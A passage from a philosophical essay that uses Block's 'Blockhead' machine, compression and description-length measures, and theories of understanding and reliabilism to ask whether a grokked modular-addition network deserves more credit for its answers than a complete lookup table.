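This is a weak defense, though. A memorizing network can be just as confident as one that uses a rule, so confidence is a poor basis for credit. A list can also store logits as easily as answers. A list of the late network's logits for all its training sums would contain about 433,000 numbers and reproduce its scores on those sums exactly, but it would have no entry for any other sum.

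### Block's string-searching machine

A real counterexample needs two systems that give the same answer to every possible question and still deserve different credit. Block (1981) tried to provide one for conversation in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He defends psychologism, the doctrine that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. On his definition, two systems could be exactly alike in what they do, what they are disposed and able to do, and what they would have done given different stimuli. Yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all, because they process information differently. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else.

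Block targets the most careful behaviorist definition he can construct, which equates conversational intelligence with the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He chose "capacity" over "disposition" because a paralyzed person, or one pretending to be stupid, isn't disposed to give sensible replies but could give them under other internal conditions.

The machine works as follows:

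1. Programmers list every string of sentences that someone could type within an hour.
2. They keep the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they might imitate a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
3. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
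4. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues in this way until the hour is over.

In a second version, the programmers store a branching tree with one sensible reply to each thing the judge might say. Both machines can respond sensibly to anything, so they meet the definition. But Block says each has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. He concludes that no capacity for sensible behavior is enough for intelligence.

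Philosophers later named the machine Blockhead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, it is often presented as a decisive objection to the claim that the right kind of behavior logically guarantees a mind.

Block's distinction between dispositions and capacities also applies to a network partway through grokking. During circuit formation, the rotation circuit already contributes to the training answers, but the network still fails on held-out sums. Liu and Lu's networks, trained mostly on false answers, also did poorly on unseen sums, but they did almost perfectly after the researchers filtered the networks' weights. Did the unfiltered networks have the capacity to add? Block warns against ascribing capacities too freely. Surgeons could conceivably have given Jimmy Carter a womb, but that doesn't mean the actual Carter had the capacity to bear children.

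The filter only removed parts of the weights, so it seems to have revealed an ability the network already had rather than added a new one. But a defender of the output view can't make this argument without knowing which parts of the weights carry the rule and which obscure it, and that requires knowledge of the mechanism.

### A complete table beside the rotation network

The early network can't serve as Block's machine, because it fails on most held-out sums, but a handmade table of the answers to all 12,769 sums modulo 113 can. The table gives the same outputs as the late network on the whole domain, so anyone who judges by outputs has to give them equal credit.

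As far as we know, Block's machine could never exist in our universe, but this table would be easy to make. At five seconds per sum, the clerk would finish in under 18 hours. With seven bits for each answer, the table would take up about 11 kilobytes. The network's roughly 226,000 weights, stored as 32-bit numbers, take up about 900 kilobytes, about eighty times as much as the table.

Block's judgment of the table holds even in such a small domain, since looking up a cell involves no more thought than looking up a conversation. But psychologism also requires a fully intelligent system to compare with the unintelligent one. Block could point to a human being, whereas the rotation network applies one fixed procedure to one kind of question. Once trained, it also has little of the "richness" of information processing that Block says his machine lacks, which he suggests may have something to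 do with abstract principles of problem solving and learning.

The two networks therefore can't establish psychologism as Block defines it. At most, they support the narrower claim that credit for getting a sum right depends on how the system reached the answer.

The intuition behind that narrower claim is also weaker than the one about conversation. People often memorize answers when there are few of them. An adult who recalls that 7 × 8 is 56 doesn't seem less rational than one who adds up seven eights. When an objector asks Block what he would say if people turned out to process information like his machine, he replies that no answer is obviously correct, and that common sense and psychology both count against the possibility. But the possibility isn't far-fetched for small sums and products.

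A proposed measure of intelligence shows how the contrast fades in small domains. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives a table with m entries of b bits each a score of

log₂(m) / (m × b)

The score falls towards zero as the table grows, and the paper uses this to classify Blockhead as a lookup table, however convincing its conversation is. The full table modulo 113 scores about 0.00015. The 25-cell table modulo 5, with three bits per answer, scores about 0.06, 400 times as high. Both tables answer by lookup alone, so the difference comes entirely from their size.

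Finer observations could distinguish the table from the network, but not all of them would help the output view. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that a conversational table would also have to store timings. Aunt Bertha, the person the machine imitates, would probably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge would notice if the machine didn't. Timing doesn't help with the rotation network, because it performs the same sequence of operations for every sum.

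In *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, Bonard (2024) suggests that tests of the steps between hearing a sentence and replying could expose a robot that runs on a table like Block's. Such tests would quickly distinguish the table from the rotation network. But if "behavior" includes those internal steps, the output view becomes a mechanism view.

### Whose arithmetic it is

Block answers the objection to his verdict that, because people design every machine, we could credit any machine's intelligence to its designers. He argues that if engineers build a machine that can learn and solve problems, its intelligence is its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents helped to produce it. But when his string-searching machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the tape.

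He compares this to the story of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The games look brilliant, but we can learn nothing from them about the man's own intelligence, especially since he got the method from a comic book.

This distinction fits the addition networks well. The clerk worked out every answer in the table. The researchers gave the late network the answers to its 3,830 training sums, but not the other 8,939 answers or the method of rotation. The early network's correct training answers repeat arithmetic that someone else had done. This supports step 2 without reference to held-out sums, and it applies equally to the complete table.

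However, Block doesn't think the origin of the answers is what ultimately matters. In a footnote, he imagines that a cosmic accident produced the same machine, without programmers. He says it would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would still be of the most elementary kind. On this view, the programmers only explain why the machine looks intelligent.

McDermott makes the question of origin harder. Programmers often speed up a program by computing its answers in advance and storing them. We could do this with the rotation network by running it on all 12,769 inputs, saving the results and discarding the network. McDermott argues that a conversational table could be an "optimized" version of a program that models a human mind, produced automatically without anyone thinking up the replies. He says we should grant the optimized version whatever mental states we would grant the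 original program, so we can't dismiss the table without further argument. He thinks Block's readers look at the trivial lookup program when they should consider the table as a whole.

Suppose the clerk and the network each produce an addition table modulo 113, and the entries are identical. If the network's table inherits the network's credit and the clerk's inherits none, credit depends on history, because the two tables now work the same way. If neither inherits any, credit can depend entirely on how a system produces its answers now. The second option seems more plausible for addition, because the network did the adding when it filled in the table, and looking up a cell later doesn't repeat it. The case is less clear for conversation, because McDermott's table would have to store the results of a whole mind's reactions to everything a judge might say.

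The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami accepts that Block's machine is unintelligent but denies that its internal processes are the reason. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behavior, so the example supports a form of behaviorism. In an interview with Marshall, *Turing Tests, Chinese Rooms, Sherlock Holmes, Wittgensteinian Vagueness and Descartes*, he explained that the machine can only reproduce answers that people gave it in advance, and that it would have answered unintelligently if they had given it unintelligent ones. The judge is fooled because he doesn't know that the machine's capacities are limited in this way.

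If the clerk had written 50 where the answer should be 51, the addition table would give 50 for that sum. But networks also depend on what people give them. The networks that Doshi and colleagues trained reproduced false training answers while still applying the rule to unseen sums, and a network trained on products would have learned to multiply. So the fact that a system would have answered badly if people had supplied bad answers isn't enough to distinguish the table from the networks.

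A better version of Ben-Yami's point is about how far an error spreads. Each entry in the table depends only on what the clerk wrote in that cell. The late network's answer to a held-out sum depends on a pattern across thousands of other sums, so one false training answer would probably leave it unchanged. We can detect this difference without looking inside either one.

But the table and the network, as they now are, would give the same answer to every sum. Ben-Yami compares what they would have said if someone had built or trained them differently. Block's definition of psychologism holds fixed only how the systems would respond to different stimuli, so on that definition Ben-Yami hasn't shown that their behavior differs. Someone who judges by outputs could also count what the systems would have said if built or trained differently, but they would then be judging a system partly by how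 it came to have its answers.

### When size rules out a table

Many readers object that Block's machine is impossibly large. Block considers this objection himself, using the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the machine needs about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than there are particles in the universe. The tree version is much smaller because it needs only one reply to each remark by the judge, but if the judge speaks 50 times, it still needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies.

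Block answers that his machine only needs to be logically possible. The behaviorist definition is a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. He adds that the laws of physics may not rule the machine out, since matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible and so able to store unlimited information. The programmers could also reduce the storage needed by limiting the vocabulary to the 850 words of Basic English.

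Another response is to change the definition so that a system counts as intelligent only if it responds sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block, who credits this objection to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, replies that the change concedes psychologism because it places a condition on internal processing. The new definition may also admit some version of Block's machine if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, or exclude human beings if a system has to avoid it altogether.

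Modular addition is a small example of this dilemma. The table grows with the square of the modulus, so each extra digit in the modulus multiplies its size by about a hundred. The rotation network also grows exponentially with the number of digits, though more slowly. It receives every number as a separate symbol and stores a set of values for each, so an extra digit multiplies that part of the network by about ten. A strict ban on exponential growth would therefore exclude both, while a lenient one would admit both at modulus 113. The written rule (a+b)%p avoids this growth, but the network has learned to add for only one modulus.

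Shieber uses size differently. He grants that Block's machine is logically possible, and that passing a Turing test therefore doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But a complete table of conversations is too large to exist in the physical world, so if a machine passes enough tests, we can be nearly certain that it isn't relying on one. Behavior can thus provide strong statistical evidence, though not proof, of the inner property that Block demands. Shieber claims only that this defeats Block's argument, and leaves open whether another argument might show that the Turing test is insufficient.

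*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of a model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model usually produced legal moves, although Othello has far too many possible positions for a model to memorize them all. The researchers could also tell from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

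Shieber's reasoning fails for addition modulo 113, because the table of answers is small enough to fit inside the network. By Song and Ye's estimate of capacity, the network could store about twice as many bits as all 12,769 answers take up. It could therefore get every possible sum right just by storing the answers.

We know the late network didn't store the held-out answers, because it never saw them in training. The chance that it guessed them all is negligible. If we didn't know which sums were in the training set, we couldn't tell from the network's answers whether it had learned a rule, even if every answer was correct. The complete table would pass the same held-out test only because the clerk had included the held-out answers in it.

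### Blockhead and language models

The same concern about training data arises for language models. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare a model that repeats answers from its training text to a student who has found a test's answer key online. Even a high score isn't good evidence of the student's intelligence. As a reason to take the comparison seriously, they cite Zhang and colleagues' finding that networks can memorize random labels.

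They suggest treating the claim that language models are mere Blockheads as a null hypothesis, a default assumption that researchers try to refute with evidence. Block asked whether a machine that works by lookup could be intelligent, while this hypothesis is about whether language models work by lookup. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also separates these questions and treats the second as more basic. It points out that a description of the task a model performs does not settle which algorithm the model uses.

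The second part of Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) includes modular addition in its evidence against the null hypothesis. They say that the memorization phase Nanda and colleagues found supports the view of these models as giant lookup tables, but that the later phases show transformers can learn general, rule-like algorithms.

That is a sound argument against the claim that transformers can only memorize, but it doesn't show that a particular language model has learned a rule for any particular task. Millière and Buckner describe much of the work in this field as research on toy models, which may differ from language models in size, training data and objective. They also say that direct evidence about the most capable models of the time, such as GPT-4, was still lacking.

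Their argument also leaves the dispute between the output view and the mechanism view open. Millière and Buckner hold that a model's inputs and outputs are insufficient evidence of how it works, so researchers should study its internal processing. A supporter of the output view can agree, treating the mechanism as evidence about outputs. No one can ask a language model every possible question, and learning how it works is one of the best ways to predict its answers to the others.

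On the mechanism view, the mechanism matters in its own right, even when we already know every output. For addition modulo 113, a researcher can check all the sums in moments. The complete table is therefore a better test of the mechanism view than any language model, although the verdict on the table is less striking than the verdict on Blockhead.

### Martians, clocks and pizzas

The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, holds the view most directly opposed to Block's verdict. Dummett imagines a Martian who learns a human language, or a robot that behaves in all the ways essential to a speaker of one. He says we could attribute implicit knowledge of the language to either "with as much right as to a human speaker", even if their internal mechanisms were entirely different. By the same reasoning, a system that answers every sum correctly would know how to add, whether it uses rotation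 or a table.

A comparison from Shieber shows why people disagree about this. If Peter coughs and stays in bed, he may still be faking a cold, because a real cold has a hidden cause. But it makes no sense to say that Pietro, who has been chatting in perfect Italian for an hour, is only faking his fluency, because speaking like that is what fluency is. People who think of adding as an ability like fluency will side with Dummett about the table, while those who think a rational answer needs a particular kind of cause will side with Block.

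Block accepts part of Dummett's point. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films that we enjoy. Psychologists discover that Martian minds work very differently from ours. For instance, one species might draw inferences directly from sentences of ordinary language, while the other first translates them into an artificial language that displays their logical form. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians aren't intelligent. He argues that psychologism doesn't require that conclusion, because it is only the claim that at least one kind of processing can't produce intelligent behavior, which still allows different kinds to produce it.

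An objector might still ask why our sort of processing should set the standard. The Martians could have their own word, "shmintelligence", that applies to them and not to us. Block answers that his machine isn't intelligent because of the particular way it differs from us, not because it differs at all. He admits that he can't say exactly what it lacks, but thinks he doesn't need to. If someone's definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better definition.

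The clock and pizza networks add equally well by apparently different procedures, which makes them a small-scale version of the Martian case. Few people would credit only one of them on the grounds that the clock network multiplies waves while the pizza network finds midpoints. A difference in mechanism therefore doesn't by itself justify a difference in credit, and anyone who denies credit to the complete table has to explain what is wrong with lookup in particular.

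They also cannot assume that every process other than lookup is acceptable. At the end of his paper, Block describes a computer that simulates a person by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. It stores no replies, and it would behave just as the person does when doing philosophy. But Block says it would only be calculating the paths of particles, not doing philosophy, and he thinks it is arguably unintelligent too. He raises a similar doubt about a robot that works out its replies from a description of a person's psychological mechanisms. According to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that his remarks about the robot went too far.

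## Compression and understanding as grounds for credit

Writers on grokking suggest that the late network has two things a lookup table lacks, an understanding of addition and a short description in place of thousands of separate answers. These proposals overlap, because many accounts of understanding rely on compression. Each has to give the right result for the early network, the late network and the complete table of sums modulo 113.

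### Principled understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of one thing, such as the names of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects concepts into facts and tracks those facts as they change. It reaches principled understanding when it stops relying on memorized facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them. Their main example of principled understanding is the network Nanda and colleagues analyzed.

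They compare its rotation circuit with philosophers' conditions for explanatory understanding. The circuit relies on trigonometric identities, which are true. It brings every sum under one principle, so the network can drop its stored cases, and it gives the right answer for sums outside the training set. They also link the requirement that understanding be justified to the circuit's wide scope, its consistent use and the pressure of weight decay towards simplicity.

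A circuit can be general without meeting this standard. An induction head, a mechanism that spans two layers of a transformer, completes repeated patterns. If "Michael Jordan" appeared earlier in a text, it predicts "Jordan" after the next "Michael". It works equally well for random strings, but Beckmann and Queloz say it does not embody a principle that connects facts.

The early network fails these conditions, since it gets most unseen sums wrong. The complete table does better, because its entries are true and cover the whole domain, leaving no new sum on which it could fail. But it lacks unification, because no entry depends on any other, and the case against it rests almost entirely on that condition. The pressure towards simplicity adds little to that case, because the researchers imposed it. It explains how the network came to have a simple solution, but not why the network would be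 justified in using one.

Beckmann and Queloz also limit their claim about the late network. Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence, the use of learned knowledge and skills, from fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new kinds of problem. By analogy, the rotation circuit has crystallized understanding. It applies its principle to sums outside its training data, but once training ends it can't find a new principle if the modulus changes to 127. Puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus test fluid understanding. The solver sees a few pairs of patterns, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new pattern.

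The network could learn another modulus with more training, so any fluid ability belongs to the network together with its training procedure. The early, memorizing network also has that ability, since further training turns it into the late, generalizing one, so the two differ only in crystallized understanding.

### An internal model tied to its target

The philosopher David Freeborn, in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, sets out conditions meant to apply to people and machines alike. A system understands a property of some target if:

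1. part of the system works as an adequate model of the target;
2. the model tracks the property without memorizing it;
3. stable "bridge principles" connect the model to the target;
4. the system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

For modular addition, the bridge principles specify which symbol stands for which number, which output stands for which remainder, and that the highest logit counts as the answer. Freeborn treats these conventions as part of the system, and so attributes understanding to the whole system, not to the weights alone.

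The fourth condition excludes results that only an outside investigator can extract. Liu and Lu's networks did well on unseen sums only after the researchers filtered their weights. By this condition, the unfiltered networks clearly didn't understand addition, even though their weights contained much of the rule.

Freeborn trained his own two-layer transformer on 60% of the addition table modulo 113, about 7,660 sums. After the network had grokked, he broke its logits into waves and found them concentrated on a few frequencies, as we would expect if the logits depended mainly on a + b. He concludes that the network is "correct for the right kind of reason", though he sees no sign that it grasps arithmetic beyond this task.

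He didn't aim to reconstruct the circuit in detail, so the best evidence that the network uses such frequencies to compute its answers still comes from the ablations by Nanda and colleagues. He also writes that without weight decay the system would keep memorizing indefinitely, which is too strong, because a network that Power and colleagues trained on division generalized without it.

The second condition, that the model must not memorize, is the most important, and Freeborn offers two ways to test it. Under the robustness test, the system should keep succeeding when irrelevant features of the situation change. Under the compression test, its description shouldn't grow in proportion to the number of examples. The two tests can disagree, though Freeborn expects them to agree because a system that keeps every detail of its training data should be fragile. The early network fails both, but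 the complete table fails only the compression test. It keeps every detail and still isn't fragile, because every change to a question leads to another cell with the right answer. So for a small finite task, robustness can't show what is wrong with lookup.

Freeborn has another criterion that does separate the table from the late network. He borrows it from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who calls a theory "monstrous" if it merely joins independent claims, so that evidence for one part gives no support to the others. Freeborn applies the term to the modular addition network before it groks. After grokking, one algorithm produces all the answers, so evidence that it works for some sums is evidence that it works for the rest. The complete table is also monstrous by this standard, even though every entry is right. Unless we already trust the clerk, checking the cell for 5 + 4 gives us no evidence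 about the cell for 60 + 71.

### Why understanding is usually fractured

Freeborn regards the late network as an exception. According to his Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, deep learning systems often acquire real understanding, but typically as a patchwork of locally reliable pieces. The systems' internal variables rarely match the natural variables of the target, and a small change in the input can move a system to a different piece, where it behaves differently.

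He gives three reasons. Large networks have room for patchwork solutions, training often finds them before it finds a unified one, and once the training loss is low there is little pressure to reorganize. In the modular addition experiment, weight decay supplied that pressure, and the task had a simple rule that the network could represent.

Ordinary addition in language models fits the hypothesis better. Beckmann and Queloz describe research by Ameisen and colleagues (2025) on how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One mechanism estimates the total as roughly 92, another computes that it ends in 95, and a third that it ends in 5. Together they produce 95. No single mechanism stores the answer to the whole question or carries out the whole addition.

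Freeborn doesn't think a patchwork disqualifies a system. A physicist can catch a ball without solving Newton's equations, and though the skill would probably fail on the Moon, the physicist still understands something about how balls move. If we deny all credit to fractured understanding, we will have to deny it to much of what people do. Granting it credit means that credit comes in degrees, so a network in the middle of circuit formation, with a partly formed rotation circuit and many stored answers, would deserve some.

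Another of Freeborn's experiments shows how hard it can be to assign that credit. He trained two systems on Tycho Brahe's sixteenth-century observations of Mars. One fitted curves directly to the planet's position in the sky. The other had built-in assumptions, including that Mars moves around the Sun on an ellipse, and had to find only the details. This second system estimated the orbit's eccentricity, or how far it departs from a circle, at 0.096; the modern value is 0.093. Freeborn admits that one could credit much of this success to the assumptions rather than to the learning. The case for crediting the addition network with its method is stronger, because nobody gave it the idea of rotation.

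### Compression during grokking

Compression promises a way to measure what the table lacks. Suppose we want to send someone a set of data. We can send a model along with whatever information they need to correct its errors:

total length = length of the model + length of the data given the model

Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one with the shortest total description, counting both the model and the corrections for its errors. As DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, a lookup table saves nothing, because it leaves no errors but is as long as the data it replaces. For the 3,830 training sums modulo 113, that is about 26,000 bits. The written rule (a+b)%113 also leaves no errors and takes nine characters, or 72 bits at eight bits each.

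The length of a trained network is harder to measure. Its Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that would print its weights, and no general procedure can calculate that number. A compressed file gives an upper limit, because the file and the program that unpacks it together reproduce the weights. But most of the information in raw weights is noise from random initialization and training. DeMoss and colleagues therefore simplify the weights first, accepting any change that alters the training loss by less than a chosen tolerance, and then compress the result. The resulting files are 30 to 40 times smaller than those produced by simpler methods.

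Researchers measured the complexity of networks learning modular arithmetic. With suitable regularization, the measured complexity rose while a network memorized its training set and fell as it generalized. Without regularization, it stayed high and the network never generalized.

The main runs used a tolerance of 1. If the loss used natural logarithms, as is usual, a simplified network could stay within that tolerance while giving the right answer a typical probability of only 37%. The measurement therefore describes a rougher network than the one that answers nearly every question confidently. The rise and fall also appeared at other tolerances, so it doesn't depend on that choice.

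The circuit efficiency account relies on small weights, but a network with small weights can still need a long description. DeMoss and colleagues use a simplified formula in which a weight ranging from 0 to λ in steps of δ holds log(λ/δ) of information. With a range of 1 and steps of 1/1,024, that is 10 bits. Weight decay limits the range, but halving the range removes just one bit, and a network can still store details in the fine digits. DeMoss and colleagues therefore also add random noise to the weights during training, which makes the fine digits useless for storing details.

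The timing of compression is a problem for basing credit on it. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) tracked effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that a weight matrix uses. Their transformers memorized the training data within 250 steps and reached 95% test accuracy after 6,500 to 21,000 steps. Rank fell most steeply about 900 steps after that. Forcing the embedding to have a low rank kept 15 of 20 runs from grokking at all. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a signature of grokking rather than its cause. If credit depended on this kind of compression, a network would earn most of its credit only after it could answer nearly all unseen sums correctly.

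### Compression as evidence about outputs

A supporter of the output view can also value compression, because short descriptions predict good answers. DeMoss and colleagues cite a bound on the error rate for new inputs from the same source as the training data. With probability 1 − δ, where δ is now the chance that the bound fails,

error on new inputs ≤ training error + √((K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

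Here K is the length of the model's description and n is the number of training examples. With 3,830 examples and no training errors, a 26,000-bit description gives an upper limit on the error rate of more than 100%, which is no guarantee at all. A 72-bit description gives a limit of about 11%, with 95% confidence.

This explains why we should expect more from a compact solution before we test it, but it gives us no reason to prefer the late network to the complete table, because we already know every answer either will give. A supporter of the mechanism view who wants to use compression against the table has to show that compression matters for its own sake.

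### Intelligence as outputs per bit

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, by Kang-Sin Choi, makes compression part of what intelligence is. The definition of intelligence density is

log₂(N) / C

where N is the number of independent outputs a system can produce and C is the length of its description in bits. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to describe the other more briefly.

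Multiplication shows how the measure works. A table of single-digit products has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so it scores log₂(100)/700, or about 0.0095. Long multiplication uses the same table plus about 100 bits of rules for carrying, for a total of 800 bits. There are 10²ⁿ possible questions for n-digit numbers, so it scores about 6.6n/800. At one digit that is 0.008, slightly worse than the table. At ten digits it is 0.08, and the score keeps rising with n because the method stays at 800 bits. A table of two-digit products, with 14 bits for each answer, scores only about 0.0001.

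Choi therefore looks at how the score changes with size, not at its value at any one size. A system knows a domain if its description stays fixed while the number of outputs grows without limit, and memorizes if its description grows with that number. Some systems fall between the two and compute without knowing. For example, an electronic circuit that adds numbers of a fixed width always gives the right sum, but wider numbers need a bigger circuit.

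The definition works badly on the addition networks. Choi measures a neural network by the total size of its weights. If each weight takes 32 bits, the four ways of answering sums modulo 113 score as follows:

| System | Description in bits | log₂(N) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | 72 | 13.6 | 0.19 |
| Complete table | 89,000 | 13.6 | 0.00015 |
| Early network | 7,200,000 | 13.6 | 0.000002 |
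| Late network | 7,200,000 | 13.6 | 0.000002 |

The early and late networks get the same score because they have the same number of weights and Choi's definition doesn't require correct outputs. The table scores higher than either network.

Choi would reply that scores at a single size mean little. But the network has a separate symbol for each number and can't take any others, so there is no larger domain on which its score could grow. In Choi's scheme, it is closest to the fixed-width adder, which computes without knowing. If we train a new network for each modulus, the score falls as the modulus grows, because the embeddings grow much faster than log₂(N).

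The late network would probably rank ahead of the early one if we used compressed length, as DeMoss and colleagues do, instead of raw size. It might not rank ahead of the table, since we can't tell from a fall in complexity how short the description finally becomes.

### The choice of language

Even a compressed length depends on how we write the description. Miller and colleagues explain description length with two people, one of whom sends a model to the other. The two must first agree on, among other things, which models to expect. If they agree on bell-curve distributions with fixed widths, the length of the model reduces to a penalty on the squared weights. The late network then has a shorter description than the early one only if its weights are smaller, so "compression" here means having the small weights that weight decay favors.

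*Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) uses a different code. It sorts each layer's weights into four equal groups by size, cuts the resulting grid into 4 × 4 blocks, and scores each block by how rarely small random programs produce it. In a 48-layer transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 97, this score also dropped sharply as the network generalized. But it was already high early in training and stayed high during memorization, whereas DeMoss and colleagues saw complexity rise at that stage. The score also depends on the order in which a layer's neurons are listed, even though reordering them along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes.

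The standard defense is that changing the programming language alters a Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator. That amount eventually stops mattering as a domain grows without limit, but for a single table with 12,769 cells it can determine whether the rule or the table counts as simpler. If a language had a built-in command for printing this table, the table's description would be as short as the rule's. People who find the rule simpler are relying on a language that has addition built in but not this table.

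### Short descriptions without understanding

A short description can also be a poor sign of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, contrast two ways of shortening Brahe's records. Kepler replaced two decades of observations with three laws of planetary motion. An ingenious stenographer could have fitted the same records into a much smaller book by using shorthand, but nobody would have understood the planets any better.

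They therefore reject the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's slogan that "comprehension is compression". On their account, understanding a domain means having a mental model of how its parts are related. Such a model makes much of the domain predictable, and we don't have to store what we can predict. Understanding thus produces compression, but other things can produce it too.

The addition table shows how gradual the difference can be. Since a + b equals b + a, the clerk can leave out nearly half of the 12,769 cells and keep 6,441. This uses a fact about addition, but the clerk still looks up every answer. Each row is also the row above it shifted by one place, so the clerk could keep only the first row, which lists the numbers from 0 to 112. To add b to a, the clerk starts at a and counts b places along, returning to 0 after 112. The clerk is now adding, much like moving around a clock, instead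 of looking up a stored sum. The description got shorter at each stage, but we can't tell from its length alone where lookup ended and addition began.

Some short programs show no understanding of addition. A program that answers 0 to every sum is shorter than the rule for addition, and one that always gives a + b + 1 is almost as short as the rule but is wrong every time. If compression were enough for understanding, both would qualify. Choi accepts this consequence for wrong rules and calls a system that generalizes by them powerful but poorly calibrated. Freeborn avoids it by treating compression as necessary but not sufficient, since the compressed model must also capture regularities that really hold in its target. As an example of compression that fails this requirement, he mentions image classifiers that rely on the background of a photograph instead of the object in it.

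### Lookup and representation

Cameron Yetman's *Representation in large language models* distinguishes lookup from processing that uses representations, internal states that stand in for features of the world, without measuring description length. Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables reliable behavior related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in producing that behavior. A map of Toronto meets these conditions when someone navigates with it, but not when they use it to soak up spilled milk.

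The late network appears to qualify. Its hidden layer contains waves in a + b, which carry information about the sum, and when the patterns that depend on these waves are removed, the network does worse than guessing. A more specific test of whether the network uses this information would be to turn the internal angles by one step and check that the answer goes up by one. Beckmann and Queloz report a similar experiment on the model trained on Othello moves. When researchers changed the color of a disc in the model's internal record of the board, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

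However, the complete table may qualify too. The entry in the cell for 5 + 4 carries information about that sum, and the clerk's answer depends on reading it. If a stored answer can represent a sum, representation doesn't separate the table from the network. The remaining difference is that the network uses the same waves for all 113 pairs that share a sum, while each cell of the table serves one pair. The distinction therefore depends again on unification, the condition the table failed at the start. Yetman takes no position on whether a model's representations amount to knowledge or understanding.

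### From understanding to rationality

Even if the late network understands addition, its answers may not show rationality. Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms, in which good circuits run alongside crude shortcuts. They cite research on syllogisms in which a circuit handled the logical form correctly, but mechanisms that responded to the subject matter overrode it. Models were less likely to accept a valid argument with the premise that all vegetations are institutions than an equally valid one about apples and fruit. Such a model contains the logical principle but still judges the argument by its subject matter. The late network has hardly any such competition left after cleanup, but this is a fact about how its parts combine and is separate from whether it contains the rule.

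People can also notice that a shortcut is misleading them and override it, and Beckmann and Queloz treat this ability as an important difference between human and machine cognition. The rotation network runs the same calculation once for every question, with no step for checking or correcting an answer. If rationality requires that ability, neither network is rational, and understanding can at most justify crediting the late network for its method of adding.

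Choi distinguishes knowing from understanding in another way. Knowing means having a fixed procedure that covers a domain, while understanding concerns how a system acquires or changes its procedures, a topic Choi leaves for later work. By these definitions, a network that has finished training would show no understanding, however well it added. What Beckmann and Queloz call crystallized understanding would be at best a kind of knowing.

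Queloz and Beckmann suggest that the distinction between understanding and mere success seems so important to us because we constantly need to decide whom to trust and learn from. We usually see only a small part of what another person can do, often under routine conditions, and signs of understanding help us predict whether their competence will last when conditions change. Queloz and Beckmann still don't equate understanding with competence, because understanding concerns how someone's mind is organized rather than what they do.

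This explanation gives some support to the output view. If we care about understanding because it predicts good performance, it should matter less once we have checked every case. Someone who needs only the right sum modulo 113 can trust the complete table as much as the late network. We can learn more from the late network, but we can't learn its method from its answers. Queloz and Beckmann call such a combination of predictive power and illegible complexity "opaque understanding". People could learn the network's method only after Nanda and colleagues analyzed its weights.

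## Reliable processes and the basis of a correct answer

Philosophers who study knowledge have long distinguished being right from being right in a way that deserves credit. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) imagines a man called Nelson who believes a complex mathematical truth only because of confused reasoning or a hasty guess. His belief couldn't be false, but it isn't justified. A correct sum modulo 113 couldn't be false either, so its truth alone doesn't earn credit.

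Goldman and the other philosophers in this debate wrote about people's beliefs, so applying their theories to the addition networks goes beyond what they claimed. This application assumes only that an answer, like a belief, can be right or wrong and comes from some process, so the networks don't need to have beliefs.

### Justification by reliable processes

Goldman proposes process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Perception, good reasoning, introspection and remembering are generally reliable, while wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization are not. A reliable process can still produce some false beliefs, so a justified belief can be false.

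Memory and reasoning need a special rule because they work on earlier beliefs, and even a perfect memory will return a falsehood if it stored one. Goldman therefore asks whether their results are mostly true when the beliefs they start from are true. He calls this conditional reliability and adds that the starting beliefs must also be justified.

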